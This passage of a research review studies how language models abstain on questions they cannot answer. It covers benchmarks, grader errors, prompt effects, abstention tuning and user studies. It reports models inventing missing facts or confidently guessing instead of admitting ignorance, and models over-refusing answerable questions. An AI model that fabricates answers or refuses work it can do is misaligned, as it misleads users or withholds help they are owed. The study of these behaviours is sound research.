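Testers should also grade a sample by hand, because even a few grading errors can badly distort a low rate. *AbstentionBench*'s grader, Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. If it misgrades refusals and answers at the same rate, a model that refuses 2% of its known questions will appear to refuse 14%. Thakur and colleagues' grader did better, matching the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 replies. The annotators disagreed mostly about replies that first admitted ignorance and then denied that the item existed.

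### Tests built from unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 data sets into a test of more than 35,000 questions. Some have false premises, some are matters of taste, and some omit essential information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. Most are therefore unanswerable, and the closest to unknown questions are those whose answers changed after the model's training. Across 20 models, size made almost no difference to how well they abstained. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was hardly better than the version with 8 billion.

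Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, based on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the versions without this training, even on maths and science. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Longer reasoning generally made this worse.

More recent results suggest that the size of the harm depends on the model and on the grading. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured abstention on the same benchmark before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. With no instruction about abstaining, F1 fell by 1.2 to 2.6 points for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, but by 14.9 points for one with 3 billion. Thakur and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in 13 models. Without documents,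 reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average, and just over half of the lost abstentions became denials that the item existed. If denials count as abstentions, reasoning instead raises the average by 1.9 points. Reasoning seems to have replaced "I don't know" with "there is no such thing", which is worse for the user, but a lenient grader would miss the change.

Some of *AbstentionBench*'s labels are also doubtful. Li and colleagues looked for questions on which four of their own models all disagreed with the published label. They found 560 among the 3,247 questions (17.2%) taken from Known-Unknown Questions, Amayuelas and colleagues' data set. The rate was above 32% in two other subsets, on moral dilemmas and medical cases, but only 0.9% in a subset of school maths problems.

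The four models may share mistakes, since three came from the same family and all had similar training, so these figures are not rates of proven error. But the individual cases Li and colleagues describe are convincing. The moral dilemmas come with an instruction to reply only "A" or "B", yet many of their labels require the model to abstain. One medical question asks which operation removes the whole breast and lists "mastectomy" as an option, but its label also requires abstention because someone had deleted the patient's details. A question from the 17.2% subset asks how new deep-sea technology will affect marine archaeology, which a model can reasonably discuss. When Li and colleagues removed the two worst subsets, the F1 scores of all five 14-billion-parameter models they compared rose by about five points.

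Meng and colleagues tried to avoid ambiguous cases by generating the questions that a model should decline to answer. They invented people, works and records, combined real-sounding things in unsupported ways, or left out information needed to choose an answer. Their 1,080 test questions consist of 213 such questions and 867 ordinary ones from public sources. The table shows five of the nine models they tested.

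| Model | Right answers, ordinary questions | Abstentions, ordinary questions | Abstentions, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48.3% | 5.7% | 92.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.2% | 3.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.3% | 36.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.7% | 32.9% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.4% | 0.1% | 11.3% |

Qwen3 8B would rank first if the test contained only unanswerable questions, but Meng and colleagues rank it third. They go too far in calling its abstentions on ordinary questions unnecessary, because they never checked which of those questions each model could answer. Only 53.5% of the answers Qwen3 8B attempted were right, so it may well not have known the answers to many questions it declined. The overall score gives no credit for abstaining on an ordinary question, so a guess scores at least as well as an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues criticise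 this incentive to guess.

A simple classifier using only letters and words, such as "observatory" and "festival", also separated the generated questions from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.98. A model could therefore learn to refuse questions with similar wording without learning anything about the limits of its knowledge. Developers who write their own unknown questions should run the same check, and they can avoid much of the problem by asking about real facts that the model repeatedly failed to recall.

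### When the prompt causes the abstention

The same model may abstain at very different rates under slightly different instructions. Meng and colleagues' standard prompt tells the model that it is a careful question-answering system and explains when to abstain. When they replaced it with a shorter prompt offering the same choices, Llama 3 8B's abstention rate on the generated questions rose from 11.3% to 72.8%, and the share of ordinary questions it answered correctly fell from 41.4% to 37.5%.

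*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that listing "Unknown" as an option can lead models to choose it even when a question has a definite answer. Three models were given logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Adding an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had almost as large an effect. On four multiple-choice tests, including medical exam questions, the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time.

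Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. When they removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would get 50% right, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a model either knew the answer or guessed at random, it knew only about a third of the answers. The model was therefore uncertain about many of these problems, and abstaining on them was not obviously a mistake. One model explained that it had picked "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty", which suggests it was looking for a way to express doubt. However, a classifier that read the models' reasoning labelled 40.6% of these abstentions as following reasoning that had reached the right conclusion, so at least some of the loss looks like real over-refusal.

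Tests should use the prompt that users will have. They should also ask the known questions a second time without mentioning abstention. If the model answers correctly only then, the prompt has caused the refusal, and changing its wording may do more good than further training. The same comparison can show how much a model's ability to abstain appropriately depends on being told that it can. One of Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models, which had been rewarded for abstaining, had an F1 of 74.9 on *AbstentionBench* when told that it could abstain and 62.3 when not told. Its training had taught it to follow that instruction more than to recognise when to abstain.

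### Whether tuning improves the trade-off

Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft questions are a better match for unknown questions. They let models search wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 and wrote 300 questions about things documented only later. Players can look up the answers, but the tested systems could not. Another 700 questions had answers in the searchable pages. The models could also answer from memory, so abstaining was correct only when neither the pages nor memory was enough.

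The study included three small models tuned to abstain. Trust-Align uses preference training to teach a model to answer only from documents, and Abstain-R1 rewards a model for refusing and explaining what is missing. "Before" refers to the models before this tuning, and abstentions score zero for accuracy.

| Model | Correct abstention, before → after | Answerable questions attempted after tuning | Accuracy on answerable questions, before → after |
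|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 43.6% | 49.1% → 22.7% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7% → 87.7% | 73.1% | 49.1% → 44.9% |

Trust-Align 3B's abstentions were not well chosen, although the first column alone would make it look like a great success. The original model scored 43% on the questions that the tuned version declined and, by subtraction, about 57% on those the tuned version attempted. The gap would be much wider if the tuned version had sorted its questions well.

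Thakur and colleagues plotted correct abstention against attempts at answerable questions for these models and for 40 settings of 27 others. They concluded that tuning increases one at the expense of the other instead of improving the trade-off. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% correct abstention and attempted more answerable questions (78.7%).

That comparison is demanding, since many of the other models are far larger. A developer will usually care more about whether tuning improved the model they started with. Abstain-R1 uses its own prompt, and with that prompt the original model already abstained correctly on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. The prompt therefore accounts for 40 of the 52 points gained. Training added the other 12 and lowered attempts by only 2.8 points, so it did improve the model. All three models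 were also tested on tasks that differed from their training, because Trust-Align had learned to ignore its own memory and Abstain-R1 had trained without documents.

Outside retrieval, the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to abstain by imitation, using about 23,000 unanswerable maths problems and 57,000 answerable ones. This model had a higher F1 on *AbstentionBench* than their own method but was less accurate on answerable questions (76.7% against 85.2%), as Thakur and colleagues would predict. Their own method first trains the model to judge which of two chains of reasoning is sounder. Compared with ordinary maths training, it raised the share of necessary abstentions the model made from 45.2% to 51.8%, with almost the same precision (92.5% against 92.8%) and slightly better maths scores, so it modestly improved on the trade-off between abstaining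 and answering correctly.

Wei and colleagues' ternary reward also cut errors while losing few right answers, but it outperformed a probe on the untrained model mostly because the trained model gave better answers. Tuning can evidently improve a model, but there is little sign that tuning for abstention alone makes it much better at telling which questions it can't answer correctly.

Giving the models five retrieved passages had a larger effect. In Thakur and colleagues' test, it raised average correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% and attempts on answerable questions from 90.6% to 97.3%. Both rose in 33 of the 40 settings. When the models could request two further rounds of documents, correct abstention fell to 46.4% and accuracy barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). One model had correctly abstained on a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, but then found a page on the Magma Cube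 and treated the two as the same.

### Where current models stand

*AA-Omniscience* is one of the few tests with up-to-date scores for leading models. The models get no tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

so partial answers and abstentions both count as zero. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have come fourth.

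Scores have risen a lot since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the top score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The increase is probably larger than it looks, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

The leading model still often guesses when it lacks the answer. Its score of 67 with 79% right means that about 12% of its replies were wrong and about 9% were abstentions or partial answers. So when it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and the best models by that measure are two versions of Gemini 4, at 4%. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, comes next at 8%, so a low rate is not evidence of broad knowledge. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

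Which model is best again depends on the error penalty λ, which the main score sets at 1. With λ = 3, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 36 = 43, and with λ above roughly 6.6 it would do worse than a model that always abstained. None of these figures measures over-refusal, because the test doesn't establish which questions each model could have answered. To measure it, a developer still has to sort the questions for each model and fill in the table by class.

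## Finding out whether related knowledge keeps a reply helpful

A grader can confirm that a reply about the Boardwalk admits the gap in knowledge and gives true, relevant facts, but not that the reply helped anyone. "Helpful" could mean that users like the reply, end up better informed or make fewer mistakes, and a reply can achieve one of these without the others.

Most studies of refusals measure only how much people like them, which may not match how much they help. Suppose a journalist asks which famous band played its first gig at a particular club. If the model confidently answers "The Stone Roses", the journalist may be pleased but print an error. Hearing "I don't know" may be annoying, but it could lead the journalist to look up the gig and get it right. Adding a few facts about the club might speed up that search, or the journalist might put those facts in the article without finding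 out which band it was.

### What people like

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with AI replies prepared in advance. One group saw no refusals. The other groups saw two or four refusals, which either gave no reason ("I'm unable to answer that question") or cited too little information or conflicting information. Half of the remaining replies were right and half false. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5 and rated the accuracy of the answers.

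In every group that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals. The reported averages put wrong answers about 1.6 points above refusals. Participants rated wrong answers 0.82 points less accurate than right ones, but the average wrong answer still scored near 3.1 for accuracy, around the middle of the scale, so many participants probably half believed what they read. The study therefore shows that people may prefer a wrong answer to a refusal, but not that they prefer an answer they know to be wrong. Participants also had nothing to lose by being misled.

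Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare:

| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction, no reason given | Satisfaction, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The smaller rise, in the second row, could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues did not test partial answers or redirections, so their results don't show whether related-knowledge replies would also become less helpful with repetition. They might not, because related facts change with the question, whereas participants kept seeing the same two stock reasons.

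Refusing some questions also did not lead participants to rate a system's other answers as more accurate than those from a system that never refused. People with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that sometimes refused. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tuning a model to please these users would expose them to more errors that they are less likely to catch.

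A study of safety refusals provides some evidence on offering an alternative, though it applies here only by analogy. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Every kind of refusal scored below full compliance, and a flat refusal generally scored lowest. Declining but offering related information, the closest match to a related-knowledge reply, scored somewhat better, as did explaining the refusal. "Partial compliance" scored best of the refusals, lowering positive ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

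That winning reply gives vague, general information and doesn't disclose that the model is withholding anything. If a model replied this way when it didn't know the answer, the result would resemble the bad Boardwalk reply, which discusses the club without expressing doubt. People may therefore prefer the kind of reply most likely to mislead them about whether their question has been answered. Safety refusals also differ from replies about unknown facts because the model may know the subject of its general remarks well.

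### What reviewers and model judges reward

OpenAI has trained models to give this kind of indirect help. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5. In reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related request earns

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *s* measures how well the reply keeps to the safety policy and *h* how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives.

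To isolate the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. They rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. OpenAI's automatic grader gave similar results, but its scale gives a flat refusal the lowest helpfulness score by definition, so the reviewers' judgments are better evidence. However, the reviewers were judging replies to other people's requests, and nobody tracked what the original users did next.

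Reusing the safety formula for gaps in knowledge, with *s* equal to 1 if every statement is true and 0 otherwise, would bring back the incentive to guess. Suppose *h* is 1 for a direct answer, 0.4 for related facts and 0.2 for a plain admission. On the Boardwalk question, "Oasis" is 60% likely to be right and earns 0.6 on average, related facts that are 95% likely to be true earn 0.38, and "I don't know" earns 0.2. Guessing would therefore earn the most whenever the chance of being right was above 38%. A false statement never earns less than zero, so a wrong guess loses only what the best alternative would have earned. The formula suits safety better because a model can leave out dangerous details but can't make an uncertain answer correct.

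An older method handled the conflict by training for honesty first. In *HonestLLM*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 930 requests that a language model without tools can't properly fulfil, such as looking up a YouTube channel's current subscriber count. They used DPO in two stages, each with 1,000 pairs of replies. In the first stage, one reply in each pair was honest and the other was not. In the second, both were honest and one was more helpful, so the training never favoured a made-up answer that sounded helpful over an honest one.

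The table shows the share of honest replies to 120 test requests, followed by a combined score out of 10 for honesty and helpfulness.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2%, 5.0 | 32.5%, 3.3 |
| First stage only | 62.5%, 5.5 | 58.3%, 4.6 |
| Both sets of pairs mixed together | 82.5%, 6.6 | 79.2%, 6.7 |
| Two stages in order | 91.7%, 8.2 | 85.8%, 7.4 |

The order of training evidently made a difference, and a developer could copy it by comparing related-knowledge replies only with other honest replies in the second stage. The scores are weaker evidence of helpfulness because a language model assigned them, and the researchers had used the same kind of judge to choose the training pairs. The models may have learned to write replies that this kind of judge scores highly. Self-Align used human judges, but it dealt with unanswerable questions. Many of the requests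 in *HonestLLM* also concern abilities the model lacks or live data, where the useful advice is often to check a website. Scores on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality, fell from 7.7 to 7.3.

### Whether people make fewer mistakes

Experiments on reliance come closer to the result that matters most, because they record what people do with a reply. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from an imaginary AI search engine that was right half the time. One group saw a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" in half of the AI's answers. This group agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw its answers without hedges, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. An impersonal version, "There is uncertainty,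 but it seems", had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

The researchers had put hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges helped even though they didn't show which answers were wrong. Hedges placed only on errors should do better. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), such hedges cut people's acceptance of an AI partner's errors from 59% to 34%, with no clear effect on their acceptance of correct turns. When the hedges instead depended on the system's own measure of uncertainty, acceptance of the errors it failed to mark rose from 56% to 62%. The rise is small, but it suggests a risk that when a model marks some replies as doubtful, users will trust the unmarked ones more.

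People treat replies that express neither certainty nor doubt as confident ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a trivia game about capital cities, in which players chose between relying on an AI and looking the answer up later. Nearly 90% relied on the AI when it sounded certain, and nearly as many did when it made a plain statement. After a phrase of doubt, about 90% chose to look the answer up. Each version of the game had only 25 players, and real users would probably check less often, because the game had no penalty for looking things up. The finding still matters for related knowledge, because replies give those facts as plain statements, and readers will probably take them as certain even when the reply opens with an admission of doubt.

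More detail about uncertainty can also discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to eight hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw each answer broken into supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own uncertainty score. This group clicked on a source for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty information. One person who saw the breakdown explained that the AI had already summarised "all key information". A related-knowledge reply could also discourage someone who needs to keep looking.

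Accuracy in that study was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. This is weak evidence that showing uncertainty makes no difference, because groups of 48 people answering eight questions each are too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 15 percentage points.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) comes closest to comparing a confident guess with a bare refusal. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI whose advice was nearly always wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI were less accurate but much more confident. They got 9.2% of answers right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, they averaged 75.9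 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without the AI.

In another of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Without the AI, they got 27% of questions right and declined to answer 41%, so 32% were wrong and they lost an average of half a cent per question. With the AI, they got 16% right and declined 8%, so 76% were wrong and they lost an average of 6 cents. The AI's advice was much worse than an ordinary guess at an uncertain question, so the gap would be smaller or might reverse with a model that is right 60% of the time. Working without an AI is also different from asking one and being told "I don't know".

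None of these experiments tested a related-knowledge reply, which admits ignorance and then gives related facts without an answer. They show that a well-worded admission can reduce mistakes, but that extra detail can make people less inclined to check.

### The case against related knowledge

A model that can't name the band may also have learned little about the club, so it offers related facts where they are most likely to be false. Testing whether the model recalls each claim before training addresses this in the training answers, but the trained model will state untested facts about new subjects. If each fact is 95% likely to be true and a reply contains three, about one reply in seven includes a false one. To limit this, developers can measure that rate on new questions, reduce the number of facts, and return to a plain "I don't know" where the rate is too high. If it is too high for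 most subjects, the third kind of reply isn't worth training.

True facts can also do harm if they hint at a guess. Even when the guess is often right, an openly hedged answer would serve the user better than a hint. Screening drafts with another model can catch obvious hints, but it may miss clues that only someone who knows the subject, such as a music fan, would notice.

The complaint that related facts are padding is easier to answer. The good Boardwalk reply has 44 words and takes perhaps ten seconds to read, which is worthwhile only if it shortens the user's search, say by a minute. A strict limit of two or three facts keeps such replies short. Length becomes a bigger problem when a model replies this way many times in one conversation. A developer could have the model offer the background and give it only if the user wants it.

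A more serious danger is that readers will mistake the related facts for an answer, or stop looking because of them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer in 9 of 13 cases, and they considered its explanations important for judging whether it was reliable. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that starting with "I'm not sure which band that was" should help, but in their experiment the admission came with an answer that people could accept or reject, and this reply doesn't offer one. A reader might remember the street and the dates and forget that the main question is still open. For now, the only good way to answer this objection is to test it.

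Finally, a search may serve the user better than anything the model remembers. This objection is mostly right, so related knowledge is mainly useful when a chatbot runs offline, can't access the right documents, or is asked for a fact that no indexed page contains. Even then, the advice on where to look may be the most useful part of the reply.

### An experiment that could decide it

The direct test is to give different people different replies to the same uncertain questions, and then see how many get the answer right. A researcher could run it in six steps:

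1. Choose at least 40 questions that the model gets right 30–70% of the time, with answers that an ordinary person is unlikely to know but could find within a few minutes.
2. Prepare four replies to each: a guess, the same guess with a hedge, a bare "I don't know", and a related-knowledge reply. Take the guess from one random sample of the model's answers, so that it is wrong as often as the model usually is. Leave any false facts in the related-knowledge reply, since real users would see them.
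3. Assign each participant to one kind of reply at random.
4. Let participants search the web for a limited time, then answer or leave the question blank. Pay them for right answers and deduct money for wrong ones.
5. Ask how satisfied they were with the reply before telling them whether their answer was right.
6. Test them a few days later on the answer and the surrounding facts, including any false ones. Correct the errors afterwards.

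People in the experiment need access to the web. Without it, those told "Oasis" would have a 60% chance of being right and those told true facts about the club would have almost no chance, so related knowledge would be bound to do worse. If related knowledge helps at all, it probably does so by making people search better or by keeping them from answering when they shouldn't.

The satisfaction rating measures whether participants like the reply, the later test measures whether they are better informed, and the paid answer measures whether they make fewer mistakes. As in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), researchers could also record how often participants choose the chatbot's answer and how often they check facts. Since a refusal contains no answer to choose, researchers can count how often participants name the band that the model would have guessed. If participants name a wrong guess more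 often after related knowledge than after a bare refusal, the related facts are probably hinting at it. Researchers could also ask participants whether the reply named the band, to find out whether they mistook the background for an answer.

The share of right answers shouldn't be the only test of whether related knowledge keeps a reply helpful. The table shows invented results for 100 answers in each group. Each right answer earns one point, and each wrong answer loses λ points.

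| Reply shown | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 60 | 38 | 2 | 22 | −54 |
| Hedged answer | 62 | 28 | 10 | 34 | −22 |
| Bare refusal | 50 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 5 |
| Related knowledge | 60 | 15 | 25 | 45 | 15 |

In this example, people who saw the guess gave as many right answers as people who saw related knowledge, but made more than twice as many mistakes. The hedged answer led to the most right answers but still did worse overall than a bare refusal. Real results could be quite different, and a hedged answer that prompted people to check might do best overall.

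The most important comparison is between the last two rows, because it isolates what the related facts add. To tell 50% right answers from 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

participants, each contributing one outcome. Four groups would need 1,540 people. If the researcher also wants to compare related knowledge with the guess and the hedged answer, the risk of a false alarm should be divided among three comparisons, which raises the requirement to about 513 per group.

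Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but one person's answers tend to resemble one another. The required number of answers grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of questions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed ρ = 0.20 when planning their study. With eight questions each, the factor is 2.4, so each group needs 924 answers from about 116 people. Eight answers from one person are then worth only about 3.3 answers from different people. The analysis should also allow for differences between questions, or a few easy ones could determine the result.

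An increase in mistakes would be harder to detect. Distinguishing a 15% rate of wrong answers from a 20% rate takes about 903 participants per group, with one outcome each. With only 385, the experiment could show that related knowledge leads to more right answers but miss an increase in wrong ones. A developer working on medical questions should plan for about 903 per group.

A fifth group would be worth recruiting. Its participants would see a reply in which the model admits it doesn't have the answer and suggests old gig listings, but gives no facts about the club. If they do as well as those who saw the related-knowledge reply, the developer can keep the suggestion and leave out the facts, which then wouldn't need checking.
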